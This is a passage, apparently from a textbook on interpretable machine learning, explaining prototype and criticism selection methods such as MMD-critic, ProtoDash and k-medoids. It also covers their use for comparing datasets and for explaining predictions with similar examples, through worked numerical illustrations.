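The method also returns as many criticisms as the user requests, even if nothing stands out. With 1, 10 and 20 as prototypes, the witness values at the three remaining numbers are all about 0.11. The next criticism would be 0 or 2, both ordinary members of the largest cluster. Checking the witness values as well as the instances helps, because a real gap in coverage shows up as one or a few values well above the rest.

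Among photographs of dogs, Kim and colleagues found criticisms that showed unusual colouring, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes. They described the costumed dogs as unusual but potentially frequent, so a criticism need not be a rare case or an error.

A NIPS 2016 reviewer objected that this step looks like outlier selection and that the paper never compares it with existing outlier methods. The paper does lack that comparison, which Kim and colleagues listed as future work, but the two tasks differ. When 1 is the only prototype, 10 is a criticism because its cluster has no prototype, even though 10 has a close neighbour and is hardly an outlier. DEEL's software implementation, *MMDCritic*, treats prototypes and criticisms as separate objectives, so a user can look for criticisms of prototypes chosen by another method.

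### Other selection rules

The oldest common alternative is *k-medoids*, which picks k real instances, called medoids, to minimize the total distance from every instance to its nearest medoid. *ProtoBandit* (Roy Chaudhuri, Jawanpuria and Mishra, 2022) describes the two stages of PAM, the classic algorithm for k-medoids. BUILD adds medoids greedily, then SWAP exchanges a medoid for another instance whenever that reduces the total distance.

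On the six numbers with k = 3, BUILD can start with 2, which ties with 10 for the smallest total distance to all six. It then adds 11 and 20, and the distances from each number to its nearest prototype add up to 4. SWAP replaces 2 with 1, which lowers that total to 3. MMD-critic has no swap stage, so it can't undo an early choice that turns out badly.

The two methods also treat distant instances differently. In k-medoids, the set 0, 2 and 10 has a total distance of 12, against 3 for 1, 10 and 20, a clear difference between two sets with the same MMD². But because distances in k-medoids have no upper limit, a single extreme record can pull a medoid towards it or become a medoid itself. With a Gaussian kernel, moving an instance that is already far from all the others even farther away doesn't change its effect on MMD².

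*SPOT* (Gurumoorthy, Jawanpuria and Mishra, 2021) puts k-medoids in the more general setting of optimal transport, which measures the difference between two distributions by the least work needed to move the weight of one onto the other. If the prototypes' weights are free to vary, the plan that takes the least work assigns each data point to its nearest prototype. Each prototype's weight is then the share of the data assigned to it, so the prototypes 1, 10 and 20 have weights 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6.

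When the prototypes come from the same dataset that they represent, this is exactly k-medoids. Roy Chaudhuri and colleagues extended BUILD to handle two different datasets and proved that SPOT's greedy algorithm makes the same choices as this extended version. SPOT's objective is monotone and submodular without conditions like the four above, so here the 63% guarantee does apply to ordinary data.

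*ProtoDash* (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi, 2017) keeps MMD but no longer counts all prototypes equally. It gives each prototype a weight of 0 or more and fits the weights to minimise MMD². For the prototypes 1, 10 and 20, the best weights are 0.29, 0.23 and 0.17, and MMD² falls from 0.11 to 0.07. The weights also break the earlier tie in favour of this set.

At each step, ProtoDash adds the instance with the largest value of

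average closeness to the data − weighted closeness to the current prototypes

This is the witness function with weights, so each new prototype is the instance that the existing ones under-represent most, which makes the overlap between prototypes and criticisms explicit. Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi describe criticisms as the instances farthest from the prototypes, or those with the least weight.

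ProtoDash works with any symmetric positive definite kernel, including the Gaussian kernel at any width as long as no two instances are identical. Its objective is only weakly submodular, meaning that adding several instances together can improve it by more than the sum of their separate gains, but only up to a limit. The method is still guaranteed to reach a fraction of the best possible value, but that fraction depends on the kernel values instead of being fixed at 63%. The method can also pick instances from one dataset to represent another.

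*ProtoSelect* differs from the others in using class labels. Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype Selection for Interpretable Classification*, draw a ball of fixed radius around each prototype. The ball should contain many instances of the prototype's own class and few of any other. Their method minimises the sum of

- the number of instances that no prototype of their own class covers,
- the number of times a prototype covers an instance of another class, and
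- the number of prototypes, multiplied by a small constant, usually 1/n.

A greedy search adds the prototype that reduces this sum the most, and stops when no addition reduces it. If the six numbers form a single class and the radius is 1.5, the search selects 1, then 10 or 11, then 20, and stops. The user must choose the radius but not the number of prototypes.

The penalty for covering the wrong class can leave instances near another class without a prototype. Suppose 11 belonged to a different class from the other five instances. A ball around 10 would then cover one instance correctly and one wrongly, for no net gain, and the prototype itself would still add a penalty of 1/6. The same is true of a ball around 11, so both instances would stay uncovered. In a bank's records, the customers left out would be those whose repayments are hardest to predict. Printing the number of uncovered instances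 beside the prototypes would show how many were left out.

These methods also differ in speed. Most compare every instance with every other, but ProtoBandit estimates the greedy gains from random samples. Roy Chaudhuri and colleagues report that it makes 100 to 1,000 times fewer comparisons, with results of similar quality. In *OneBatchPAM*, De Mathelin, Cecchi and colleagues (2025) speed up k-medoids by judging every exchange on one small batch of the data. They prove that the batch has to grow only with the logarithm of the dataset's size to match the original search with high probability.

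### The comparison on handwritten digits

Kim and colleagues compared MMD-critic with ProtoSelect and k-medoids on the USPS digits, greyscale images of handwritten digits from US mail. They used each set of prototypes as a classifier, giving every new image the label of its nearest prototype. MMD-critic's test error was similar to or lower than the other methods', and it fell especially fast as the first few prototypes were added. MMD-critic did slightly better with a kernel that ignored the labels than with one that set the similarity between differently labelled images to 0.

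The result modestly supports MMD-critic as a way of explaining data. The plot, which Jitkrittum's slides reproduce, runs to about 4,000 prototypes, more than half of the 7,291 training images. Nobody would look through that many, so only the far left of the curve is relevant to explanation, though MMD-critic did well there. The test also doesn't involve the criticisms.

Prototypes that classify well can also misrepresent the data. On these digits, ProtoSelect chose many more 0s than 1s, although the training set has roughly equal numbers of each. Bien and Tibshirani explain that people write 0 in more varied ways. The extra 0s help a classifier, but a reader who counted the prototypes would wrongly conclude that 0 was the more common digit.

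### Raw features or embeddings

Applying one of these methods involves four choices, and the first is which features to use for measuring distance. For tabular data, raw features usually work if they are on a common scale. In its tutorial *ProtoSelect on Adult Census and CIFAR10*, Seldon standardises the numerical columns and turns each category into a column of zeros and ones before selecting prototypes. Without this step, the prototypes would be spread evenly over incomes in dollars but look almost arbitrary in every other column.

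Distance between the raw pixels of photographs mostly reflects differences in brightness, position and background. Prototypes that differ in lighting but not in content are a sign of this problem. Using embeddings avoids it. Kim and colleagues did this for their dog photographs, using an existing network to represent each image as 2,048 numbers.

But using embeddings makes the selection depend on a model, when it otherwise needs only data. If the network gives two kinds of image nearly the same embedding, the selection treats them as duplicates and may show only one. The resulting prototypes would not reveal the omission. Repeating the selection with embeddings from a second, differently trained network can expose it, and the caption should name the network in any case. For CIFAR-10, Seldon took the embeddings from a classifier trained on the same dataset, so the selection reflects distinctions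 that help tell those ten classes apart.

Sometimes the analyst wants the selection to depend on the model. *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels* (Khanna, Kim and colleagues, 2018) replaced the Gaussian kernel with one that compares instances through the trained model's gradients, to find which training examples were most responsible for a set of predictions. *Alike Parts* (2026) adds a term to a k-medoids objective so that the prototypes cover a wider range of feature importances from a random forest.

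### Kernel width

The kernel width determines which values count as close, and a poor choice can spoil both the prototypes and the criticisms. If γ is 0.01 instead of 1 for the six numbers, values 10 apart have a closeness of 0.37, and the clusters blur together. Greedy search selects 2 and then 11, which lowers MMD² to 0.04. Adding any third value raises it, so two prototypes appear to be enough, even though 20 is 9 away from the nearest one.

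The method would also choose a poor criticism. The witness value is 0.07 at 20 but −0.14 at 10, because the prototypes over-represent the area around 10. The method would therefore return 10, the immediate neighbour of the prototype 11. A criticism nearly identical to a prototype is good evidence that the kernel is too wide.

If the kernel is too narrow, no instance is close to any other, so MMD² equals 1/m − 1/n for every set of m prototypes. For example, any two of the six numbers give an MMD² of 0.33. A sign of this problem is that random sets do as well as the greedily selected one.

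With labelled data, a user can try several widths and keep the one whose prototypes classify held-out instances best. Seldon chose ProtoSelect's radius this way for a census dataset, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Twenty prototypes chosen from 1,000 people classified new people with an accuracy of 0.813, compared with an average of 0.723 for ten random sets of twenty. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because about three quarters of the people in the full dataset earn $50,000 or less, and always predicting this would be more accurate than using the random sets.

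This test is not possible without labels, and Kim and colleagues left the effect of the kernel as an open question. Adding several kernels together reduces the dependence on a single width. *EndoCIL* (2025), which selects endoscopy images for a classifier to revisit as it learns new classes, sums Gaussian kernels of several widths, all scaled to the average squared distance between images. The user still has to decide how many kernels to add and how far apart to space their widths.

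### Number of prototypes

MMD² shows how much each additional prototype contributes. For the six numbers with γ = 1, it goes

0.65, 0.21, 0.11, 0.07, 0.03, 0

as the set grows from one prototype to six. The curve flattens after the third, which is a reasonable place to stop. *CRUMB* (2026) offers an automatic version of this rule. It selects training data for a model that reads its training set afresh at each prediction, and can stop adding instances once MMD no longer improves significantly.

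If there are too few prototypes, the criticisms are typical members of clusters that have none, as 10 was when the only prototype was 1. If there are too many, the prototypes start to repeat one another and no criticism stands out. On real data the curve often bends gradually. In that case, it may be better to choose the number based on how much time the reader has, since an analyst with ten minutes can't study 200 customers. ProtoSelect may also return fewer prototypes than requested. When Seldon requested 50 from CIFAR-10, it returned 31 because adding another would not have improved the objective.

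### Per class or overall

Prototypes selected from the whole dataset follow its class proportions, so a small class can end up with none. If 3% of a bank's customers defaulted, ten prototypes may well include no defaulters. Counting the prototypes in each class reveals any that are missing. The usual remedy is to run the selection separately for each class, as *EndoCIL* does. Every class then gets prototypes, but their numbers no longer reflect how common the classes are. Showing a new colleague five repaid loans and five defaults would badly mislead them about the default rate, unless the caption stated the true proportions.

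Chanda, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *UniPROT*, try to solve the problem with a single overall selection. They show that k-medoids gives its prototypes unequal weights, consistently so on CIFAR-10, and argue that minority classes tend to get the low ones. Their method gives every prototype the same weight and chooses those that minimise the transport cost. It has the 63% guarantee, and on imbalanced datasets it represented minority classes better without lowering accuracy on the majority.

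Equal weights can also force a prototype to represent instances that it doesn't resemble. With three prototypes for the six numbers, each must represent exactly two values. If the prototypes are 1, 10 and 20, then 20 must also represent 11, and 10 must also represent 2. The total plain distance is 18, the same as for the prototypes 1, 2 and 11.

K-medoids avoids this by letting the weights differ, and the analyst can print each weight beside its prototype as a count, such as "stands for 3 customers" or "stands for 1 customer". Chanda and colleagues think that people find weighted prototypes hard to interpret. That may be true of a weight like 0.289, but a count of customers is much easier to read.

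## Answering questions about a data distribution

Selected instances can help answer six questions that people tend to ask about a dataset. Most of the selections below need only data, so by themselves they are not evidence about any model. The examples always need an accompanying number or plot, because someone who sees ten instances out of ten thousand can't tell how many others are like them.

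| Question | Instances to show | What to put beside them |
|---|---|---|
| What is typical? | Prototypes | The share of the data that each one stands for, and bar charts of the main features |
| What is rare or badly covered? | Criticisms | The number of instances close to each one |
| Which instances look mislabelled? | Instances whose labels clash with those of their neighbours | The error rate found on checking them, and the rate in a random sample |
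| How do two datasets differ? | One set of prototypes shared by both | Each prototype's share of each dataset |
| How have the data changed? | One set of prototypes shared by all periods | A line plot of the shares, with the variation to expect from chance |
| Which part of one population resembles another? | Members of the first chosen to represent the second | The base rate, and the result of a simpler rule |

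### What is typical?

The *Health and Lifestyle Survey Questions Tutorial* for AI Explainability 360, an open-source toolkit, summarises the income questionnaire from a US health survey. It uses ProtoDash to select 10 of the 10,175 respondents and give each a weight, and compares their answers with bar charts of all respondents' answers.

The prototypes appear to match the data well on savings: respondents without savings of more than $5,000 outnumbered those with them by about five to one, and the prototypes split five to one. For monthly family income, the most common answer was the top bracket (above $8,400), but the ten prototypes fall into ten different brackets, so counting them would wrongly suggest that incomes were spread evenly. The weights partly correct this, since the prototype in the top bracket has the largest weight, 0.18.

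The tutorial concludes that most of these people have little in savings, but the full rows give reason to doubt it. Four of the ten prototypes have no recorded answer to the savings question, and they are the only four in the highest of three income categories. The same pattern holds for five other respondents whose answers the tutorial prints. The survey probably put the question only to poorer families, so the five-to-one ratio would describe only them, not the whole population. Someone reading the ten complete rows can spot this pattern, which a bar chart of the recorded answers can't show. A table of missing answers by income category for all 10,175 respondents would show whether the question was restricted in this way.

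### What is rare or badly covered?

Criticisms are the natural examples here. The Alan Turing Institute's *Prototype and Criticism Models* gives a hypothetical example of customer transactions in which the prototypes are frequent small purchases and occasional large ones, and the criticisms are bulk buyers. Working with real data, Gurumoorthy and colleagues used ProtoDash to look for criticisms among the 0s and the 7s in MNIST separately, and found badly written digits.

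A criticism shows that an unusual instance exists, but not how many similar instances the data contains. A bulk buyer presented as a criticism looks the same whether the data contains one bulk buyer or 500. Counting the instances within a fixed distance of each criticism would distinguish the two cases.

The Alan Turing Institute also suggests checking hiring data for bias by seeing whether the prototypes leave out certain demographic groups. This check is sensible but easy to misread when there are few prototypes. If a group makes up 5% of applicants, ten applicants drawn at random will include nobody from it 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ = 0.60). The average distance from each group's members to their nearest prototype is a better measure because it uses every applicant.

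### Which instances look mislabelled?

A simple way to find possible labelling errors is to flag every instance whose label differs from most of its neighbours' labels. Looking for criticisms within one class can also find them, since a 4 labelled as a 9 would probably lie far from the real 9s. Neither method can distinguish a wrong label from an odd instance, such as the ugly but correctly labelled 7s in MNIST.

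Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2025), in *What is Different Between These Datasets?*, found a suspicious group while studying something else. They took HELOC, a set of credit reports on about 12,000 people, and split it by whether an outside agency's score was above 70. In the high-scoring group 26% had defaulted, compared with 67% in the other. They trained many near-optimal decision trees on each group and averaged each feature's importance across the trees. They then looked for the 50 high-scoring people whose removal would bring the two groups' feature importances closest together.

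Of those 50 people, 44 had defaulted, although on average 99% of their credit accounts had never been overdue and their credit histories were longer than usual. Babbar and colleagues treat them as a reason why the two groups differ. But wrong labels or ordinary bad luck, such as losing a job, would also produce this pattern, and we can't tell which it was from the rows alone. Someone would have to check the original records, both for these people and for 50 randomly chosen defaulters from the same group, to see whether the flagged cases contain more errors.

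### How do two datasets differ?

Selecting prototypes for each dataset and comparing them does not reveal whether the datasets differ, because the prototypes can differ even when the datasets come from the same source. Williamson and Henderson (2020) demonstrate this in *Understanding collections of related datasets using dependent MMD coresets*. They drew two random samples of 250 photographs from US high-school yearbooks of the 1990s, then selected weighted prototypes for each sample from the same pool of 15,367 photographs. The two selections had no photograph in common.

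Their solution is to choose one set of prototypes for all the datasets and let only the weights differ. (A *coreset* is a small, usually weighted, set of instances that stands in for a large one.) Suppose last year's values were 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 20, and this year's are 0, 1, 9, 10, 11 and 20. With 1, 10 and 20 as prototypes for both years, the shares of the data nearest to each are

last year: 3/6, 2/6, 1/6

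this year: 2/6, 3/6, 1/6

Values near 1 have become rarer and values near 10 more common. Williamson and Henderson fit their weights by minimising MMD² instead of counting, but the reader compares the weights in the same way. In their samples from the 1990s and 2000s, photographs whose weights rose tended to show straight hair, and those whose weights fell tended to show wavy hair and fringes.

Shares also vary by chance. In a sample of 250, a share of 10% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so chance alone could explain a gap of less than about 5 points between two such samples.

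Babbar and colleagues also compare shares around common prototypes, and add a second measure, the average distance from each prototype to its nearest instances. They tried this on Adult, a dataset from the 1994 US census, with nine prototypes that combined low, middle and high values of age and education. Women were much rarer than men around one prototype, a graduate of about 40 who earned over $50,000. Simple counts reveal most of this difference, since 29% of the men and 10% of the women in their sample earned that much. The prototype adds the combination of age, education and income.

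They also looked for the 50 women who contributed most to the difference in feature importances between women and men. These women were older and better educated than average, and Babbar and colleagues describe them as highly educated women who mostly were not earning well. Although 38 of them earned less than $50,000, the other 12 (24%) earned more, which is over twice the rate for all the women in the sample. Whether they were underpaid depends on what men of the same age and education earned, and the 50 examples include no men.

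The method was more useful when Babbar and colleagues compared 16,058 heart signals recorded by smartwatches with 3,000 produced by a simulator. The simulated signals were about as close to their nearest prototypes as the real ones were, but too few of them resembled two of the prototypes and too many resembled a third. Babbar and colleagues suggest adding noise like that in the two underrepresented prototypes, which someone running the simulator could do. The distances came from a network trained partly to detect an irregular heartbeat, so the comparison could miss differences that don't matter for that task.

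### Training a classifier to find the difference

Babbar and colleagues' other method trains a network like ProtoPNet to tell which dataset an instance came from, then shows the prototypes it learned for each dataset. They applied it to 928 recordings of people and 864 of synthetic voices, all speaking the same two sentences. The prototypes were half-second segments. Some of the prototypes for human speech were silent, because the people paused before speaking while the synthetic voices began at once.

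Babbar and colleagues take this as a characteristic of human speech and suggest adding a random pause to the synthetic voices. But the pause could just as easily come from how someone trimmed the files. A histogram of the initial silence in all 1,792 recordings would show how widespread the difference is, but explaining it would require knowing how the recordings were made.

A score measures how well these prototypes cover the data across a range of similarity cutoffs. At each cutoff, every prototype covers the same share of the recordings, those most similar to it. The score is the percentage of recordings that at least one prototype covers, averaged over all cutoffs. The seven audio prototypes scored 87.1 out of 100. A single prototype always scores 50, however badly chosen, and seven prototypes whose similarities were unrelated to one another would score 87.5. The score therefore needs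 to be compared with that of a random set of the same size.

Babbar and colleagues' tests on datasets with known differences are better evidence. They built two sets of mammograms to differ in tissue density, and the prototypes showed that difference in the original data and in five resampled versions. In another test, one dataset contained pictures of 30 kinds of office object and the other contained 35 kinds of household object. The prototypes included all 30 office kinds and 34 of the household kinds, though this took 200 prototypes per dataset. They warn that a classifier may need only some of the differences to tell two datasets apart, so its prototypes may not show the rest.

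### Comparing collections of text

Bista, Mathews and colleagues (2018), in *Comparative Document Summarisation via Classification*, select news articles that show how coverage of a topic changed between two periods. For each period, one version of their method maximises

−MMD²(selected articles, same period) + λ × MMD²(selected articles, other period)

The first term favours articles typical of their own period, and the second favours articles unlike the other period's. The constant λ sets the balance between them. In the paper's example, February's climate articles cover the Paris agreement and March's cover coral bleaching, while both months also have articles on rising sea levels. The selection would tend to leave out the sea-level articles, however common they were, because they don't distinguish the months. That suits a reader who wants to know what is new, but anyone who took the selected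 articles as typical would overestimate how much the coverage had changed.

Bista and colleagues tested the selections on crowd workers in India, using coverage of restrictions on the slaughter and sale of beef. Each worker saw four articles from each of two months, then decided which month new articles came from. Accuracy was at least 7% better with selections made using this objective than with the alternatives, provided the program optimised all the articles together instead of adding them one at a time. The test used only pairs of months that automatic classifiers had separated well, because people seemed unable to classify articles from the other pairs. Automatic classifiers trained on at most 16 selected articles per period did worse than those trained on every article, which were only 70% to 76% accurate.

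Recent comparisons of training text for language models rely more on statistics. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) compares the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* with the BabyLM 2026 corpus, a mixture that includes speech to children, dialogue and simple Wikipedia articles. It includes short sample passages and a table of each corpus's properties. An encyclopaedia entry on quinsy next to a few lines of dialogue makes the difference in style obvious, but only figures for the whole corpora can establish how general it is. Babbar and colleagues propose comparing text by attributes such as topic and sentiment instead of by instances, because two documents can differ in many ways at once. The two approaches work well together, because a few selected documents can illustrate a difference that the attributes have established.

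### How have the data changed?

Shared prototypes extend easily to a series of periods. Williamson and Henderson divided their yearbook photographs into 12 decades, from the 1900s to the 2010s, and plotted each prototype's weight over time. Most prototypes' weights peaked around the date of the photograph itself, although the method hadn't used the dates, which is some evidence that the method tracks real changes in style.

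Sharing prototypes can also make a change look smaller than it is. The average date of each decade's weighted prototypes was pulled towards the 1940s and 1950s, because mixtures of the same photographs had to represent every decade. The earliest decades also have very little data, with only 35 photographs from the 1900s.

In *Explaining Data Changes with Prototypes*, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) select new prototypes as data arrive and measure how far the prototypes have moved. Their measures include the mean minimal distance between the old and new sets and the mean displacement of their centres. RACE-P, an algorithm built on this idea, detected changes about as well as established methods such as ADWIN and Page-Hinkley.

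Karolczak, in *Explainable AI*, selects prototypes using a random forest, so the selection depends on a model. The distance between two instances is 1 minus the share of trees in which they reach the same leaf. For example, two instances that share a leaf in two of three trees are 1/3 apart. Retraining the forest can change these distances even if the data stay the same.

As the two yearbook samples from the 1990s showed, prototypes can also move when the data distribution has not changed. To estimate how much they move by chance, an analyst can randomly split one period's data in half, select prototypes for each half, compare them, and repeat this many times. A movement between periods is good evidence of change only if it is larger than nearly all the movements between halves.

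Stępka and Stefanowski (2025), in *Explaining Concept Drift through the Evolution of Group Counterfactuals*, answer the related question of how a model's decisions changed by grouping counterfactual examples and tracking how the groups move. A bank that wants to know whether its customers have changed needs the earlier methods, because retraining could change the model's decisions even if the customers stayed the same.

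### Which part of one population resembles another?

Gurumoorthy and colleagues tested ProtoDash's ability to represent one dataset with instances from another on MNIST, where the right answer is known. They chose 200 prototypes from 1,500 images of all ten digits to represent target sets that they skewed more and more towards one digit. When the target contained only that digit, ProtoDash put all the weight on images of it. (There were only about 150 images of each digit to choose from, so a count of the 200 prototypes would mean less than their weights.)

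The ProtoDash paper used the prototypes to classify the target images and compared the results with those from MMD-critic and k-medoids. K-medoids did slightly better when there was no skew, and ProtoDash did much better when the skew was large. But in this comparison the other methods chose their prototypes without using the target set, so the result mostly shows the value of using it.

Gurumoorthy and colleagues used data from a retailer with about 80 million online customers, 2 million of them in its loyalty scheme. They picked about 1.5 million regular customers to represent the loyalty members and showed the retailer's experts the 100 with the largest weights. The experts said that 83 of the 100 joined the scheme in 2017.

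How impressive this is depends on the base rate. The researchers knew of 9,878 customers who joined in 2016, out of roughly 78 million, or about 1 in 7,900. At that rate, 100 customers picked at random would most likely include no joiners. But a retailer looking for likely members would start with its most active customers, and the prototypes were very active on average. Their average number of visits was in the top 1% and their average spending in the top 2%. Even if everyone who joined in 2016 came from the top 1% by visits, only about 1 in 80 of that group would have joined, so 83 in 100 is still impressive.

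There is no comparison with an equally short list made by a simpler rule, such as the 100 regular customers with the most visits. Those customers would be far more extreme than the top 1% and might have joined just as often. It would also help to know whether the retailer had invited such customers to join.

### From "represents well" to "affects"

Gurumoorthy and colleagues also applied ProtoDash to 40 questionnaires from the US health survey. They selected ten typical respondents for each questionnaire and measured how well those ten represented the answers to each of the other questionnaires. The ten from Early Childhood represented Income best, followed by the ten from Occupation. In the paper's introduction, they restate this as a finding that Early Childhood "most affects" Income and cite a study of declining social mobility as support.

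The measurement can't support that step, because a good score is possible even if childhood has no connection with income. The score measures how closely the incomes of ten people with typical childhood answers resemble, as a group, everyone's incomes. If there were no connection, those ten people would be a random sample with respect to income, and a random sample can represent incomes reasonably well.

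The AI Explainability 360 tutorial repeats the study. Early Childhood again ranks first, but Physical Functioning is second, Occupation drops to 25th, and Income's own prototypes rank 28th. If the score measured relevance to income, Income itself should rank first.

How the tutorial codes the answers may explain part of this. It treats each answer as a separate category when selecting the prototypes, but uses the raw answer codes when scoring them. The code for the top income bracket is 12 and the code for refusing to answer is 77, so the scoring treats a refusal as a very large income. The tutorial draws more cautious conclusions than the paper, and presents the method as a low-effort way to find ideas for proper studies.

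A better start would be to tabulate childhood answers against income for the same people, which would show whether the two are associated. Showing that one affects the other would also require ruling out common causes, such as the parents' wealth.

### What a handful of examples cannot settle

Even weighted prototypes may not give accurate proportions. For the values 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 20, ProtoDash gave the prototypes 1, 10 and 20 weights of 0.29, 0.23 and 0.17. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25, whereas the true shares of the three clusters are 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. The weights are not meant as counts, so if readers need proportions, counting the instances nearest to each prototype is safer.

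Correlations are harder to recover. Imagine two banks with 100 customers each:

| | Low debt, repaid | Low debt, defaulted | High debt, repaid | High debt, defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Bank B | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |

For both banks, k-medoids with two prototypes picks one customer with low debt who repaid and one with high debt who defaulted. Each prototype represents 50 customers at Bank A, and can represent 50 at Bank B too. Yet the correlation between debt and default is 1 at Bank A and 0.6 at Bank B. To see this difference, a reader needs the table itself, or a scatter plot if the features are continuous.

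No selection rule can return examples from a group that is missing from the data. This matters for a suggestion in Molnar's textbook, which discusses a photo classifier that labelled two Black people as gorillas. Molnar thinks reviewing prototypes and criticisms before release might have exposed the problem, for instance by revealing a lack of photographs of people with dark skin. The conjecture is reasonable, but he doesn't report a test of it.

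Whether this would have worked depends on the data and the embeddings. If the training set contained a few such photographs and the embeddings separated them from the rest, they could well have appeared as criticisms. If the embeddings placed them close to other pictures, the selection could have missed them. If there were none, a reviewer would have had to notice their absence while looking through many images. A more reliable method would be to select prototypes from a reference collection known to include the group, then count how many training photographs lie close to each. A prototype with almost none nearby would show that the training set lacks photographs like it.

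## Explaining one prediction with similar and contrasting examples

Explaining a single prediction with similar or contrasting examples requires choosing a distance, a number that is small when two instances are alike. That choice determines which examples appear and what they are evidence of.

### Scaling the features

The simplest choice is the straight-line distance between the features of two instances, x and x′:

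distance(x, x′) = √ Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The sum runs over all the features. On unscaled data, this formula can pick very odd neighbours:

| | Income | Age | Raw distance | Scaled distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 50,000 | 30 | | |
| Customer A | 50,500 | 60 | 501 | 3.0 |
| Customer B | 52,000 | 31 | 2,000 | 0.14 |

Customer A is the nearest by raw distance, despite being twice the applicant's age. The 30-year gap adds less than 1 to A's distance, because income differences are in the hundreds or thousands of dollars. If the bank recorded income in thousands of dollars, A's distance would be 30 and B's would be 2.2, so B would be the nearest.

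The usual remedy is to divide the difference in each feature by that feature's spread. With spreads of 20,000 for income and 10 for age, A's distance is √(0.025² + 3²) = 3.0 and B's is √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.14.

The spread is often the standard deviation, which a few extreme values can inflate. Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, describe a distance that uses the median absolute deviation instead, meaning the median distance of the values from their own median. For the values 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 20 this is 5, and it stays at 5 if someone mistypes 20 as 2,000. The standard deviation would jump from 7 to 744. (The median absolute deviation has its own weakness: it is 0, and so useless as a divisor, for any feature on which more than half the instances share one value.)

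Scaling gives a typical difference in age the same weight as a typical difference in income, but the model may weight them differently. If the bank's model ignored age, A would be the better example, because A's income is only $500 from the applicant's.

### Four distances and what they show

Bringing the model into the distance is one way to deal with this. Poché and colleagues give formulas for the main options, which in slightly simplified form are:

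| Distance between | Formula | What a close neighbour shows |
|---|---|---|
| Raw features | √ Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² | The two instances are alike in the data |
| Last-layer embeddings | √ Σ (hᵢ(x) − hᵢ(x′))² | The network represents them alike |
| Weighted features | √ Σ wᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² | They are alike in the features that matter most to the model |
| Feature attributions (COLE) | √ Σ (cᵢ(x) − cᵢ(x′))² | Their features contributed to the output in similar ways |

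Here h(x) is the network's last hidden layer for x, w holds one weight per feature, and c(x) holds each feature's contribution to the output for x. Only the raw distance is independent of the model, so it failed Hanawa and colleagues' randomisation test.

*Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning* (Kenny and Keane, 2019) compares a few ways to get the weights. One sets a feature to zero throughout the training data and records how much the predictions change. Another shifts each feature up and down by 20%. Both produce a single set of weights for the whole dataset, which works poorly if, say, debts affect the predictions only at low incomes. A local alternative is to fit a linear model around the input, as LIME does, and use its coefficients as the weights.

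COLE, which Kenny and Keane introduced in the same paper, compares feature contributions. In a linear model, a feature's contribution is its value times its weight. The difference between two contributions is wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), so COLE gives the same result as a weighted distance with squared weights. The two distances differ when the model is not linear. Suppose a model awards one point for every $20,000 of income, up to a maximum of four. Applicants earning $90,000 and $200,000 both get four points, so COLE puts the distance between them on this feature at 0. They are good neighbours for explaining the score, but the applicant who earns $90,000 may well think their incomes are too different to compare.

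For image networks, COLE can work on the last layer instead of the pixels. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*, contrast this with the more common practice of comparing the layer's activations directly. Take a layer with two units, whose weights for the predicted class are 2 and 0.1:

| | Activations | Contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 5, 1 | 10, 0.1 |
| Image P | 5, 4 | 10, 0.4 |
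| Image Q | 4, 1 | 8, 0.1 |

Q is closer by activations, at a distance of 1 compared with 3 for P, but P is closer by contributions, at 0.3 compared with 2 for Q, because the unit on which P differs hardly affects the score.

Kenny and Keane tested seven weighting methods by using each one in a nearest-neighbour classifier and measuring how often that classifier agreed with the network. COLE did best. The test is sensible because neighbours that predict a different output can hardly explain the network's. But two classifiers can agree on the output while relying on different features, and Kenny and Keane describe the method as closer to justifying a prediction than to making the network transparent. COLE also selects the wrong neighbours if the attribution method supplies the wrong contributions.

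### Which layer, and whose prediction

When neighbours are found using embeddings, the choice of layer strongly affects which ones are returned. Dong and colleagues retrieved neighbours for a picture of a blue car on a white background, using different layers of the image network ResNet18. Early layers returned pictures with similar colours and textures. Middle layers returned cars with similar bonnets, headlights and visible wheels. The last few layers returned vehicles in general, some of which looked quite unlike the car in the picture. A reader shown only one of these sets would form an idea of what the network responds to that depended on the layer used.

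Their method then makes a prediction by taking an equally weighted vote among the neighbours' labels, as in any k-nearest-neighbours model. But the vote comes from a new classifier built on the network's embeddings, and the user usually wants to know about the network itself.

Dong and colleagues show that the neighbour vote and the network have comparable accuracy, but this doesn't show that they agree. Two classifiers that are each right 95% of the time can disagree on as many as 10% of inputs. On MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, the neighbour vote was in several cases more accurate than ResNet18, so it must have given different answers for some pictures. Anyone who uses this method to explain an existing network should report how often the two agree and whether they disagree on the prediction being explained. Alternatively, they could deploy the neighbour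 classifier itself.

The neighbours may also have affected the network during training. *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (2021) reports that predictions and errors changed overall when an input's nearest neighbours were missing from the training set.

Similar examples are often most useful when the network is wrong. In one of Keane and colleagues' illustrations, a network classifies a handwritten 6 as a 1. The nearest training image in the network's representation is a 1 with much the same shape, which makes the mistake understandable.

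### When the reader sees a different likeness

Even a well-chosen neighbour doesn't show whether the model responded to, for example, the colour or the shape of a red, round object. For tabular data, this is easily fixed by printing each feature's share of the squared distance. After scaling, age accounts for practically all of the squared distance between the applicant and customer A, while age and income each account for half of the squared distance between the applicant and customer B.

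Pictures have no columns to print. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, alter the picture instead and see whether the model still finds it similar. They worked with ProtoPNet, the bird classifier that scores patches of a photograph against learned prototypes. Their program makes five altered copies of each photograph, with changed hue, lower saturation, lower contrast, warped shapes or smoothed texture. For each one,

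importance = similarity before the change − similarity after it

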